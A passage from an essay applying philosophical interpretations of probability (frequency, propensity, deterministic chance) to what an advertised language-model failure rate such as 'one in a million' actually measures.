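In Service C, one prompt in a thousand carries all the risk, and these risky prompts fail once in a thousand tries. Suppose they are requests to add up long columns of figures, and that office staff and bookkeepers both use the service. Bookkeepers ask for these sums ten times as often as office staff, who mostly want help with letters, so the failure rate over bookkeepers' prompts is ten times as high.

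| Group | Share of all uses | Share of the group's uses that are long sums | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 8/9 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Bookkeepers | 1/9 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The bookkeepers see 1/200 × 1/1,000, or five failures per million uses, and the office staff see 1/2,000 × 1/1,000, or half a failure per million. The average over all uses is 8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 5 = 1, so the operator can truthfully advertise one failure per million, although neither group experiences that rate. Five-ninths of the failures occur in the bookkeepers' one-ninth of the uses.

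If both groups used service A instead, they would see the same rate of one failure per million, because every prompt would carry the same risk. The more unevenly failures are spread across prompts, the more the rate depends on who uses the service.

### Choosing the reference class

Suppose one of the bookkeepers' sums comes out wrong. On the frequency reading, how likely that use was to fail depends on which uses we count. The failure frequency is one in a million among all uses, five in a million among bookkeepers' uses, one in a thousand among long sums, and 1 among exact replays of the failed use.

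Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek's example is the probability of living to 80, which differs for males, for non-smokers and for philosophy professors. A frequentist can give a probability for each class but, it seems, not for an individual person.

Von Mises accepted this consequence and held that probabilities exist only relative to a collective. A rate therefore has to come with a description of the uses it covers, and the four numbers for the failed sum don't conflict because they are rates over different collectives. Reichenbach went further and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. That works fairly well for insurance, where records run out long before the class shrinks to one person. It works badly for a program with a logged seed, where the narrowest class is the set of exact replays and every rate is 0 or 1. To get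 a rate in between, someone has to choose to leave the seed out of the description. A user could defend that choice on the grounds that nobody knows the seed when sending the prompt, but this defence relies on what people know as well as on frequencies.

A reference class can also be too artificial to be useful. Hájek describes a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that his own probability of being under seven feet is one half. An operator could similarly lower its advertised failure rate by counting trivial test messages. If its own software sent nine of these for every real use and none of them failed, the rate would fall tenfold, but customers would see just as many failures as before.

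Repeated tests can change the class less visibly. In *More Agents, More Reliable*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave three models the official web pages of nine chemicals and asked each model ten times for each chemical's hazard statements. After excluding three technical errors, they had 267 responses, which they caution are not independent demands because they all concern the same nine pages. Ten responses about acetone give a frequency for acetone but provide little evidence about a tenth chemical.

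Hájek notes that other interpretations of probability arguably also have reference class problems, so the difficulty may not count against the frequency interpretation in particular.

### Applying a frequency to the next use

Someone about to rely on a model's answer cares whether that particular answer is wrong, but the frequency of failure in a single use can only be 0 or 1. Some critics say that von Mises ignored this problem of the single case instead of solving it. Karl Popper developed the propensity reading because he was dissatisfied with how the frequency reading handles single cases.

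A frequentist can still offer guidance about the next use. Many philosophers accept the principle that someone who knows that a fraction x of a suitable class has some feature, and nothing else relevant, should be confident to degree x that a given member has it. A bookkeeper about to send an unspecified prompt should then be confident to degree five in a million that the response will fail. After typing a long sum, the bookkeeper should raise that to one in a thousand. Both numbers describe the bookkeeper's confidence rather than a property of the use, so they are consistent with von Mises's restriction. However, the principle is an addition to the frequency reading, and applying it still requires choosing a reference class, since the class must be "suitable".

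### Infinite series and their order

The infinite series that Reichenbach and von Mises relied on raises two further problems. The first is that the limiting failure rate depends on the order of the uses. If one in a million uses fails in an endless series, the series contains infinitely many failures and infinitely many successes. One could therefore reorder it so that every nine successes are followed by a failure, without leaving out any use. The limiting failure rate would then be one in ten.

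The limiting frequency of failures can depend on the order in which the uses are listed. Listing them by time does not pick out a single order, because a large service runs on many machines, and its uses arrive in one order and finish in another. Hájek makes a similar point with coin tosses on a train that shunts back and forth, where the order in time differs from the order from west to east. A better reply is that if the uses are independent and all carry the same risk, any order fixed without looking at the outcomes gives the same limit with probability 1. This theorem is sound, but it uses a probability to explain why a frequency is stable, even though the frequency was supposed to explain the probability. Order does not matter for a finite log, because shuffling the entries does not change the count.

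The second problem is that no service runs forever. The limit is a claim about what would happen if the same users kept using the same machines without end and the machines never wore out. Hájek doubts that there is always a fact about what would happen in such a case. Strictly, evidence can't establish the limit either, since any finite run is compatible with any limit. A service with no failures in its first billion uses could in principle fail half the time after that. Hájek adds that von Mises understated how much his definition excludes. Collectives are infinite, so if "probability of death" has no meaning for one person, it has none for a million people either. "One failure per million uses" would then have no strict meaning for any service that has ever existed.

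Von Mises's defenders can answer that collectives are idealisations, like the frictionless surfaces of physics, meant to explain why real frequencies are stable. On this view, an engineer who assigns a service a rate of one in a million proposes a model of it and then checks the model against finite records. That describes what engineers do quite well, but it gives up the original claim that a probability simply is a frequency, because the records are now evidence for the probability.

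Unlike coins, programs let a frequentist avoid appealing to infinity. With 2³² possible seeds and a fixed set-up, p(x) is a share of a finite collection, and someone with enough computing time could count it exactly. But the seeds represent possible uses, most of which will never occur. Pierre-Simon Laplace also counted possible cases as equal in his classical interpretation of probability two centuries ago, and his critics asked what "equally possible" could mean if not "equally probable". A frequentist who counts seeds has to answer the same question about how the program chooses a seed. One answer is that the program draws each seed about equally often over many uses, but with billions of seeds, this is again a claim about a very long run.

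### When the mix of prompts changes

The people who use a chatbot in December may ask different things from those who used it in June. Venn knew the same problem from social statistics. Average lifespans and deaths from smallpox look steady over a few years but drift over a century, so a statistician can have too much data as well as too little. Coins and dice show no such drift. Venn replaced the real series with an imaginary one whose proportions stay fixed, and admitted that this was an assumption.

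Ladkin and Littlewood hold that an operating history supports a failure rate only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They give an example to show that "very similar" is not enough. A particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it routinely fails at its normal job. The combination is missing from the supplier's records because ordinary customers never send it. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two input distributions differ at only one point.

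No chatbot could meet this standard. A less strict approach is to update the weight given to each group of users. Suppose the bookkeepers' share of uses doubles from 1/9 to 2/9. The operator can work out the new rate without further tests: 7/9 × 0.5 + 2/9 × 5 = 1.5 failures per million. Zhao recommends stating a date, a version and a population with every rate, along with the changes that would require a new assessment.

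Updating the weights cannot help with kinds of prompt that nobody has tested. Tunctürk and colleagues describe a way to show how uncertain each kind's share of future uses remains, given the records. If m of the M uses in a log are of some kind, they put that kind's expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that reflects how cautious the assessor wants to be. For a kind that never appears in a log of a million uses, an s of 2 gives a range from zero to about two in a million. If those prompts always failed, they could add about two failures per million uses to a service advertised as having one. Their study used an assumed profile, so Tunctürk and colleagues did not apply this part of their method to real records.

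The new rate of 1.5 per million also depends on the assumption that the model's failure probability for long sums will stay at one in a thousand. The operator took that figure from past uses and applied it to sums that no one had yet sent. That is reasonable if something about the set-up keeps the probability the same while the users change. A frequentist can report that the frequency has been stable so far, but needs a further claim about the set-up to explain why it should stay stable.

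## Reading the rate as a propensity of the set-up

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed a claim of this kind in the 1950s. On his propensity theory, a steady frequency appears because the same conditions keep recurring, with the same tendency to produce the outcome. The failure rate for long sums should then stay at one in a thousand while the users change, because the weights, the temperature and the rest of the set-up have stayed the same. (People who evaluate AI systems also use "propensity" for what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do, usually without Popper's theory in mind.)

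### How Popper came to the idea

Popper started out as a frequentist. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934, he tried to repair von Mises's frequency theory. He let a single event have a probability only in a formal sense, as the frequency in whatever series people had in mind when they spoke of its probability.

Quantum mechanics made it hard to accept that only sequences of events have probabilities. Physicists say that a radium atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, and they seem to mean the individual atom. Popper complained that when such statements caused trouble, physicists fell back on treating probabilities as measures of our ignorance. He wanted the probabilities of single events to be facts about the world.

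Popper's favourite example was the two-slit experiment, in which particles pass one at a time through a plate with two slits and hit a screen. With both slits open, the pattern of hits is not the sum of the patterns that each slit gives alone. According to Miller (2007), in *Tres pasos de las frecuencias a las propensiones*, Popper's explanation was that each particle goes through one slit, and the other slit does nothing to the particle but changes the propensities of the whole arrangement. Popper thought the experiment came close to deciding the issue against the frequency view, but Suppes (1974), in *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*, could not see how. Suppes's doubt seems justified, since a frequentist can keep a separate series of hits for each arrangement of the slits.

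Popper published the propensity theory in papers from 1957 and 1959. He still considered the frequency theory consistent and did not think the familiar objections to infinite series had refuted it.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had reached part of the idea by 1910. He wrote that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a person's habit, and that an endless series of throws would bring out its full effect. When Popper presented his 1957 paper, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite remarked that Popper had expressed the frequency theory in the same admirable way as Peirce. Miller thinks such comparisons miss most of what Popper went on to say. Popper also differed from Peirce by attributing the property to the whole arrangement for throwing the die rather than to the die itself.

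### The loaded die

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) gives the argument he considered decisive. Someone throws a loaded die many thousands of times, and it lands on six a quarter of the time. Two or three of the throws use a fair die instead, too few to shift the frequency of sixes in the series from 1/4. A frequentist who takes an event's probability from its series must therefore say that each fair throw had a probability of 1/4 of landing on six, but the die was fair, so the probability was 1/6.

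Popper would once have replied that the fair throws also belong to a second series, made up of throws with fair dice, and take their probability from that one. He came to find this answer hopeless. If there are three such throws, the share of sixes among them can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the figure of 1/6 has to come from a long series of fair throws that nobody has made. The frequentist then has to explain why the imaginary series determines the probability and the real one does not, and can only answer that the three throws were made with a different die.

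A frequentist can adopt the rule that a series gives a probability only if all its members arise under the same conditions. Popper thought most frequentists had always taken such a rule for granted. It does not follow from von Mises's two axioms, because three throws made under different conditions do not change the limit of an infinite series, so the mixed series can still count as a collective. Under the rule, the conditions determine which series matters and what its frequency is. Popper concluded that the probability belongs to the conditions, and that a frequentist who adopts the rule has become a propensity theorist without noticing. On this view, an event can have a probability even if its conditions occur only once.

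A probability in this sense cannot be a reasonable betting rate given everything we know. Popper pointed out that we might know that three throws used the fair die without knowing which three. We would then bet on every throw at about 1/4, while still holding that the probability was 1/6 for three of them. This was his reply to the possible objection that the probability differs because we know something special about the fair throws.

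The same argument applies to a log of responses. Suppose a service answers one prompt ten million times at a temperature of 1, and that a failure requires a token with a probability of one in a million at that setting. During a test, an engineer sets the temperature to 2 for three of these responses. With one dominant good token, as in the earlier example, this raises the failing token's probability to about one in a thousand. The log should contain about ten failures, and the three responses add only about 0.003 to that total, so the frequency in the log stays at about one in a million. Applying that frequency to the three responses would understate their failure probability by a factor of about a thousand. The figure of one in a thousand comes from the temperature setting, since three responses are too few to show such a frequency.

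A careful frequentist would have separated the logged runs by sampling temperature. Eagle, a critic of Popper, grants in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (2004) that frequentists already followed this practice but could not explain why it was a good one, whereas a propensity theorist can. The argument is less effective against someone who accepts the practice but refuses to speak of tendencies, since they can define the probability as the frequency that the conditions would produce. Popper's answer was that conditions that would reliably produce a certain frequency just are conditions with a tendency to produce it.

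Popper also objected to replacing tendencies with counts of possibilities, because a bare possibility predicts nothing. An earthquake could destroy all the houses between the 13th parallels tomorrow and leave every other house standing, but nobody expects it. A count of cases supports a prediction only if the cases have equal tendencies to occur. His objection would apply to treating p(x) as just the share of possible seeds that lead to failure. Suppes thought the objection unfair to Laplace, who counted cases as equal when people see no reason to treat them differently. For seeds, Popper's argument is stronger. A service might take its seeds from a clock and use some far more often than others, and a correct count of the failing seeds would then give the wrong failure rate.

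### What "one in a million" measures

Popper did not clearly separate the long-run version of the propensity theory from the single-case version in his early papers. The philosopher Donald Gillies later did, and a probability means something different in each version.

In the long-run version, Popper at first assumed an endless series, while Ian Hacking and Gillies required only a long finite one. The set-up in service A then has a very strong tendency, close to certainty, to fail in about one use per million. The number describes the frequency of failure, not the strength of the tendency.

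For a failure this rare, the series has to be very long. A billion uses of service A should produce about a thousand failures, and the actual count would fall within 10% of that figure more than 99.8% of the time. Ten million uses should produce about ten failures, but the count would fall within 10% of that only about 36% of the time.

In the single-case version, service A has a very weak tendency to fail on this occasion, with a strength of one in a million. Ronald Giere, James Fetzer and David Miller hold versions of this view, as did Popper by 1990. In *Statistical probabilities*, Fetzer (1974) describes the dispute with frequentists as one over how probabilities and frequencies are connected, not whether they are. On the single-case view, a set-up has a propensity to fail even if it runs only once before someone deletes it.

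Miller divides the development of Popper's view into three steps. Popper first attributed probabilities to experimental arrangements instead of series, then made the single case basic, and finally dropped the need for a repeatable arrangement, so that even the outbreak of the Second World War could have a propensity. Miller considers the second step crucial and would reserve the word "propensity" for single cases. Popper himself recommended both kinds of propensity at once on at least two occasions.

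The long-run version is hard to defend. *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* points out that a fair die could, in principle, show any sequence of results. It is therefore false that the set-up in service A *would* produce a frequency near one in a million. It only very probably would, and this brings back the circularity that troubled the frequentists. Eagle also questions how the tendency could act. If each use of a service runs separately, nothing makes later uses compensate for earlier ones, so a steady frequency has to arise from something at work in every single use. A long-run theorist who accepts this is close to holding a single-case theory.

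### The weights or the whole set-up

On Peirce's view, the propensity to fail would belong to the model's weights, as the "would-be" belongs to the die. Popper argued against this view using the example of a penny. A tossed penny lands heads about half the time on a tennis court, but less often on soft sand or mud, where it can come to rest on its edge. The propensity therefore belongs to the tossing of the penny onto a particular surface. Popper compared propensity to a Newtonian force, which is a relation between at least two things.

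Language models support Popper's view that a propensity belongs to the whole set-up. With the same weights, changing the temperature can make a failing token a thousand times more likely, and top-p truncation or less precise random numbers can make it impossible or nearly so. A failure rate for "the model" is therefore incomplete without specifying how the model was run.

The philosopher D. H. Mellor thought it odd to attribute a disposition to a whole arrangement. He compared saying that a die and its throwing machine have a propensity to calling a grain of salt and a bucket of water soluble. Miller's reply uses a Galton board, on which a ball bounces down through rows of pins into one of several slots. Without the board there are no slots, so it makes little sense to say that the ball alone has a propensity to land in one. Similarly, a language model's weights alone produce only scores,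 and there is no response that could fail until a program samples from those scores.

Suárez (2004), in *On Quantum Propensities*, defends the view that a quantum system has its propensities whatever set-up physicists use to test it, and only how they show up depends on the set-up. By analogy, the weights themselves have a lasting disposition to produce certain scores for each text, which different temperatures and samplers turn into different failure rates. That disposition would explain why two services built on the same weights often fail on the same prompts. But it corresponds to many rates, one for each way of running the model, and "one in a million" is at most one of them.

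Eagle raises the opposite objection, that if a propensity belongs to the whole arrangement, too many things count as its bearers. A machine that could have crushed the coin in mid-air affects the chance of heads even if it never moves. By the same reasoning, a filter that could have blocked a response, or a power cut that could have interrupted it, would seem to belong to the set-up. In practice, an engineer can include a condition if changing it changes the failure frequency, and ignore it otherwise. The resulting list is workable for most purposes but may be incomplete.

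### Whether the users are part of it

The set-up, as defined at the start, excludes the people who send the prompts, so it has a separate propensity to fail, p(x), for each prompt x. One could instead treat the set-up and its stream of users as a larger system with a single propensity to fail on the next use. The three services look quite different under the two descriptions.

| Service | Propensity of the set-up, given a prompt | Propensity of the set-up and its users together |
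|---|---|---|
| A | 1/1,000,000 for every prompt | 1/1,000,000 |
| B | 1 for the bad prompts, 0 for the rest | 1/1,000,000 |
| C | 1/1,000 for the risky prompts, 0 for the rest | 1/1,000,000 |

If the set-up includes the users, the propensity and frequency readings give the same number for the same thing. This larger set-up tends to fail once per million uses, and a long log of its uses would very probably contain failures at that frequency. The readings would still differ on whether the propensity explains the frequency or the frequency explains the propensity, but an operator could ignore that difference.

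If the set-up excludes the users, the advertised rate, Σ w(x) · p(x), is an average of propensities and not itself a propensity of anything. The weight w(x) is the frequency of prompt x, and p(x) is the propensity to fail on that prompt. For service B, no prompt has a propensity close to the advertised rate.

Popper held that to test a propensity, people must be able to keep the relevant conditions constant from one trial to the next, which favours leaving users out of the set-up. An operator can keep the weights and settings fairly constant, but not the public. When the bookkeepers' share of uses doubled in the earlier example, the overall rate rose while the propensity for long sums stayed the same. Only the mix of uses has changed if the set-up excludes users, but if it includes them, the set-up itself has changed and the old records are no longer direct evidence about the new one. Users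 can't be separated from the set-up completely, since other users' requests can still affect the scores through the batch.

### Whether the word explains anything

Critics, among them the philosophers Elliott Sober and Christopher Hitchcock, have complained that propensities do not explain the frequencies attributed to them. If someone asks why a service fails once per million uses, the answer that it has a propensity to do so seems to add only a name. A doctor in a play by Molière gives a similar answer when he explains that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue".

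In his reply, Popper compared propensities to Newton's forces, which nobody can observe directly but which explain accelerations. Propensities, he argued, explain frequencies in the same way. Suppes found the comparison unconvincing because Newton's forces obey definite laws. They add up in a stated way, and two particles exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Suppes could find no law of propensities beyond the ordinary rules of probability, and no proof that propensities obey even those, though such proofs exist for both frequencies and coherent degrees of belief.

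Eagle objects that propensity theorists who merely assert that a new kind of physical property exists give no evidence for it, while those who use "propensity" for whatever makes probability statements true say nothing a frequentist must reject. Miller replies that Eagle treats the propensity theory as an analysis of the word "probability", whereas Popper offered it as a hypothesis about the world, to be judged by what it helps to explain.

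The charge of emptiness has less force for language models than for radium atoms, because engineers can explain much of what produces the tendency. Popper said he would investigate a die that landed on six too often by throwing it more and then looking for its centre of gravity, with X-rays if necessary. An engineer can similarly examine the scores, the temperature and the sampling routine, and use the softmax formula to predict how the failure rate will change at an untried temperature. Softmax also makes the token probabilities add up to one, which goes some way towards the proof that Suppes wanted. A critic can reply that the scores and the sampler now provide the whole explanation. A propensity theorist can concede that and still find the word useful, as people find "fragile" useful for a glass whose molecular structure they understand. The word would be empty only if a developer quoted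 a propensity without being able to say what it was a propensity of.

### Testing a single-case claim

Gillies objects that single-case propensities are "metaphysical rather than scientific" because nobody can test a statement about one. A single use of service A either fails or succeeds, and both results are compatible with a propensity of one in a million, one in a thousand or one half.

Miller replies that a repeated set-up makes the claim testable. If each of n independent uses has the same propensity p to fail, and m of them fail, then a theorem of Jacob Bernoulli's says that for any margin ε, however small,

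P(|m/n − p| < ε) → 1 as n grows.

The frequency of failures in a long enough series will thus very probably be close to p. Suppose one engineer thinks the propensity is one in a million and another thinks it is one in a hundred thousand. If the first is right, a million uses will pass without a failure about 37% of the time. If the second is right, this will happen only about one time in 22,000. A million successes would therefore count heavily against the second engineer's estimate.

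The test depends on independence, and Popper gave an example of what can go wrong without it. A gambler wins or loses a shilling on each toss of a fair coin. An observer writes down "Red" after each toss that leaves the gambler in debt and "Blue" after every other toss. Each colour has a probability of very nearly one half. But if the tosses continue every second for a year, one of the colours will more likely than not take up at least five-sixths of the record. Each entry depends on all the tosses before it, so the observer has made millions of observations of a single experiment. Similarly, if a chatbot that stores notes about its users saves a wrong date of birth and repeats it in a hundred later responses, the log will contain a hundred failures with one cause.

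Miller's reply also leaves part of Gillies's objection unanswered. The test assumes that every use has the same propensity, and a count of failures cannot confirm this, since services A and C produce the same counts. Repeating one prompt many times can distinguish A from C, but the propensity could still vary among the repetitions. The claim that each response to a given prompt had the same propensity therefore remains partly an assumption.

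Eagle also questions why a single-case propensity should guide belief, since two services could have identical records and different propensities. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle says roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. Eagle sees nothing in a single-case propensity that would justify the principle, so defenders of such propensities must adopt it as an extra premise. Frequentists face much the same problem when they apply a frequency to the next use, so the objection does not favour either reading. *Philosophy of Probability & Statistical Modelling* argues more broadly that purely objective and purely subjective accounts both fail, because the notion of probability has had both sides from the beginning.

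### Which prompt did the failure come from?

In 1985 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that propensities cannot be probabilities. Bayes' theorem can convert the probability that a sick patient tests positive into the probability that a patient who tests positive is sick, given the illness's base rate and the test's false positive rate. But a propensity seems to work in only one direction, since an illness can tend to produce a positive test but the test has no tendency to produce the earlier illness.

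An operator who finds a failed response without its prompt faces the same problem. Suppose that only two kinds of request can fail:

| Kind of request | Share of uses | p(x) | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long sums | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 |
| Questions about dates | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate is one failure per million uses, and long sums account for 0.8 of it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the failed response came from a long sum is therefore 80%.

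The set-up has a propensity of one in a thousand to fail when it receives a long sum. It is much harder to interpret the 80% probability that the prompt was a long sum, given that the response failed, as a propensity of anything. The user sent the prompt before the program generated the response, so the response cannot have influenced what the user typed. If propensities are causal tendencies, then the 80% is a valid probability but not a propensity.

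Fetzer and Donald Nute responded by giving propensities a calculus with different rules from those of ordinary probability. Aidan Lyon suggested the milder remedy of using Alfréd Rényi's axioms for conditional probability, which do not require every probability to be reversible. But Lyon also saw a difficulty with all the main sets of axioms, which sometimes require a conditional probability for pairs of events that have no causal bearing on each other.

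Another reply moves the propensity to an earlier time. Before any prompt arrives, the service and its users together have a propensity of 0.8 in a million to produce a long sum followed by a failure, and of one in a million to produce a failure of any kind. The 80% is the ratio of the two, so the failure doesn't have to affect the earlier prompt. Eagle objects that this does little more than restate the probability calculus. The reply also works only if the set-up includes the users. Eagle notes elsewhere that a coin has a propensity to land heads when tossed, but that it is unclear what propensity it has to *be* tossed. Similarly, a set-up without its users has a propensity to fail when given a long sum, but no propensity to be given one.

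An operator who leaves the users out of the set-up can most naturally accept that some probabilities are propensities and others are calculated from them. Eagle discusses such a proposal by Hans Halvorson and doubts that it can explain why the calculated probabilities should obey the usual rules of probability. That objection is less serious here because the 80% can be read as a frequency, meaning that about eight of every ten failures in a long log will have come from long sums. The calculation requires both the propensities of the set-up and the frequencies of the prompts, so neither reading is enough on its own.

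### How finely to describe the conditions

Eagle also argues that propensities bring back the reference class problem they were meant to solve. A failed use ran at temperature 1, on a certain chip, on a busy afternoon, with a particular seed. Each selection of these details defines a set of repeatable conditions that may have its own long-run propensity. A single-case theorist can avoid choosing between these sets by including every detail of the occasion. But then no other use repeats those conditions, and no record of other uses can be evidence about this one.

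Miller suggests that we can stop refining the description of a set-up when no further refinement that people can carry out would change the frequency. A half-silvered mirror meets this standard. It lets some photons through and reflects the others, and nobody knows a practical way to change the proportions by adjusting the conditions. A Galton board may meet it too, even if its physics is deterministic. An experimenter with perfect control over the funnel that releases the balls might be able to send every ball into the same slot, but random molecular motion prevents such control. A language model's seed has the same role as the funnel, but an operator can set it by typing a number.

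## Deciding whether a program with a fixed seed has propensities

Suppose an operator types in one of the 16 possible seeds for the toy generator described earlier, and a program uses the generator's first number to complete "The capital of Australia is" at a temperature of 1. Seed 7 gives 0.375, so the answer is Canberra. Canberra's interval ends at 0.867, and only seeds 12 and 15 give higher numbers. Both lead to Sydney, so the failure probability for this prompt is 2/16, or one in eight.

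However, no single run seems to have that probability. The program cannot fail with seed 7 and cannot succeed with seed 12. Likewise, if only one seed in a million fails on a larger generator, that seed always fails and the others never do. The prompt, the seed and the set-up, including the batch, together determine the response, so its probability of failing seems to be 0 or 1. It is therefore unclear what the one-in-a-million figure is a probability of.

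### Denying that there is any chance between 0 and 1

Popper, who invented the propensity theory, would not have given a deterministic program propensities between 0 and 1. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, quotes him as saying that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". Popper could still speak of the propensities of dice and pennies because he thought the physical world was not deterministic. David Lewis agreed that determinism rules out such intermediate chances, arguing that if a coin's chance of landing heads is zero or one, it cannot also be 50%.

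Neither gave much of an argument. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, gave several, and the most intuitive concerns possibility. If an event has some chance of happening, it should be possible given the laws of nature and everything that has happened so far. Suppose the toy program has received the Australian prompt and seed 7 is already in its memory. Every course of events that starts from there and obeys the laws ends with "Canberra", so a wrong answer is impossible and its chance is zero.

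This argument applies to much more than computers. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, it implies that no tossed coin has ever had a 50% chance of landing heads. Glynn points out that a meteorologist can give a hurricane a 35% chance of reaching southern Florida without any opinion about the basic laws, and that doubts about those laws are no reason to withdraw the forecast. Schaffer can reply that the forecast expresses a well-informed degree of confidence rather than a chance in the strict sense. But then most of what people call chances, in casinos and in biology, might not be chances in that sense either.

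### Chances that leave the seed out

Glynn argues that an event's chance can differ between levels of description, just as everyone agrees it can differ from one time to another. Glynn's example is a cross between two pea plants that each carry both versions of the genes for pea shape and pea colour. Mendel's laws give the offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. Deterministic physics might also settle which peas this particular offspring will have, which gives a chance of 0 or 1. Glynn accepts both chances. Applied to a language model, this view makes the chance of failure one in a million at the level of prompts and tokens, and 0 or 1 at the level of the generator's states.

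Glynn also argues against tying every chance to the basic laws. Suppose that physics almost determines the colour and shape of the peas, but leaves an astronomically small possibility of a different result. Both outcomes are then possible, and Mendel's 3/16 can still be a chance. Now suppose physicists discover that the tiny possibility does not exist. By Schaffer's standard, the 3/16 was never a chance, which is hard to believe because the discovery has no bearing on how peas inherit their colour.

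Glynn holds that a chance has to come from a law, and counts the laws of genetics as laws because they support predictions and explanations and can be confirmed by experiment. The rule that each token appears with its softmax probability also meets these conditions, at least while the random-number generator works well. The rule could be a law even though an engineer could change it tomorrow, since Mendel's laws also hold only because of the way some organisms happen to reproduce.

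Barry Loewer defends a related view using Lewis's own account of laws, on which the laws belong to the summary of the world's history that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit. Loewer argues that the best summary of a world that obeys Newton's deterministic mechanics would include a probability distribution over the universe's possible starting states, and that the probabilities that follow from it would be chances. Schaffer objects that a summary with the exact starting state would be more informative, since it would imply every later event. Glynn answers that it would still leave out what tends to happen in situations of a given kind. Similarly, a log of every seed a service has used would let someone reconstruct every response, but it would lack the failure rate given by the much shorter statement "Long sums fail once in a thousand tries."

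Donald Gillies's long-run theory assigns propensities to sets of repeatable conditions. If the conditions include the prompt and the setup but not the seed, repetitions can differ and produce a stable failure frequency, even though the seed determines each result. If they also include the seed, every repetition is the same and the propensity to fail is 0 or 1.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, offered a formal reply to critics' suspicion that chance at a coarser level is only ignorance, which they thought earlier defenders had not fully answered. They treat a history as a path through a system's possible states. In a detailed description of the toy program, each state includes the generator's number, and two histories that match up to some moment match forever. In a coarser description, each state includes only the text so far, so the histories of seeds 7 and 12 match until the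 end of the prompt and then split, one leading to Canberra and the other to Sydney. They split in this description whether or not anyone has read the seed, so the split is not due to anyone's ignorance.

A split between two paths does not by itself give either path a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* describes the philosopher John Norton's example of a ball resting on top of a specially shaped dome. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there forever or to start rolling at any moment, but they assign no probability to any of these possibilities. Someone who believes in coarser chances therefore still has to explain why the wrong answer about Australia has a probability of 2/16 and not some other number.

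### Where a spinning wheel's probabilities come from

The method of arbitrary functions, which the French mathematician Henri Poincaré made famous, offers an explanation. Imagine a wheel with 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black. The strength of a player's push determines exactly how far the wheel turns, and so which colour stops at the pointer. An extra 1/36 of a turn changes the colour. Suppose the player's pushes turn the wheel anywhere between 10 and 20 times. This range contains 360 narrow strips, alternately red and black.

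Now draw a curve over the range to show the probability density of each amount of turning. If the curve has no sudden jumps or spikes, the area above each red strip is almost the same as the area above the black strip next to it. Adding up the strips gives red a probability of about one half. More exactly, if the curve is never steeper than M, the range has length L and each strip has width w, then

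|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ M · L · w / 4.

If the curve rises linearly from 10 turns to a peak at 15 and falls linearly to 20, the probability of red is within 0.3 percentage points of one half. For a player who spins less hard, whose curve peaks at 12, it is within 0.7 points. The curve is the "arbitrary function" of the name because its exact shape hardly affects the probability.

A good random-number generator has much the same effect as the narrow strips, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated streams and the failing seeds are scattered among the others. If a service takes its seeds from a clock that counts microseconds, an hour contains 3.6 billion readings, and about 3,600 of them will cause a failure on a prompt with a p(x) of one in a million. As long as the start times are spread smoothly over the hour, close to one use in a million will fail, whatever their exact distribution.

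This reasoning no longer holds if the clock counts only seconds. The hour then contains 3,600 seeds, and there is a 99.6% chance that none of them fails on the prompt, which makes the failure rate for the hour zero. If one does fail, the rate could be about one in 3,600. A fairly small range of pushes gives a stable result for the wheel because half of its strips are red, but a stable rate for a one-in-a-million failure requires seeds spread over many millions of values.

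The method derives the probabilities of the colours from the curve, which is itself a probability distribution over pushes, so it doesn't settle whether the curve describes frequencies, propensities or beliefs. However, two people who disagree about the curve, or about what it means, will still get the same probabilities for the colours, provided they both think it is smooth. If an operator types in the seed, the curve becomes a single spike, and the method then gives no support to the figure of one in a million.

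### Treating the number as a measure of ignorance

Like many engineers, an expert panel convened for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered software failure "basically a deterministic process", according to the commission's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013). The panel said probabilities are needed because knowledge of what makes software fail is incomplete.

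The best argument that the failure probability reflects a person's knowledge is that it can change while the program stays the same. Suppose one engineer assigns a probability of one in a million to a failure in last Tuesday's use. A colleague with the seed log reruns the program, sees the failure, and assigns it a probability of 1.

But ignorance alone does not lead to any particular number. Someone who has never heard of the model knows even less than the first engineer, yet has no reason to choose one in a million over one in ten. The figure is right because one in a million of the possible seeds fails, whatever anyone believes. The two methods that the NRC's researchers chose to develop also base their numbers on the software. One runs it on many test cases, and the other estimates its faults from the quality of the work that went into it. A state of knowledge is good only if it matches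 the program, even if defenders of the ignorance view are right that tests reduce ignorance and that the remaining probability still describes a state of knowledge.

The panel also had a different kind of ignorance in mind, since engineers who assess a reactor's shutdown software do not know which faults it contains or which inputs will trigger them. With a language model, an engineer might know p(x) exactly and lack only the seed of the next use. Finding a fault in the shutdown software improves predictions about all its later runs, but learning the seed of one response does not help predict the next if the service draws a fresh seed each time.

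### Calling the model nondeterministic whatever its implementation

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that the random number generator does not belong in a description of a language model. On what Beckers calls the literal interpretation, the model runs on a deterministic machine and only appears to behave randomly. On the idealized interpretation, the next token is a random variable with the probabilities that the model computes, regardless of how a computer imitates one. A failure probability of one in a million is then a probability of the model's response to a prompt and does not depend on a seed.

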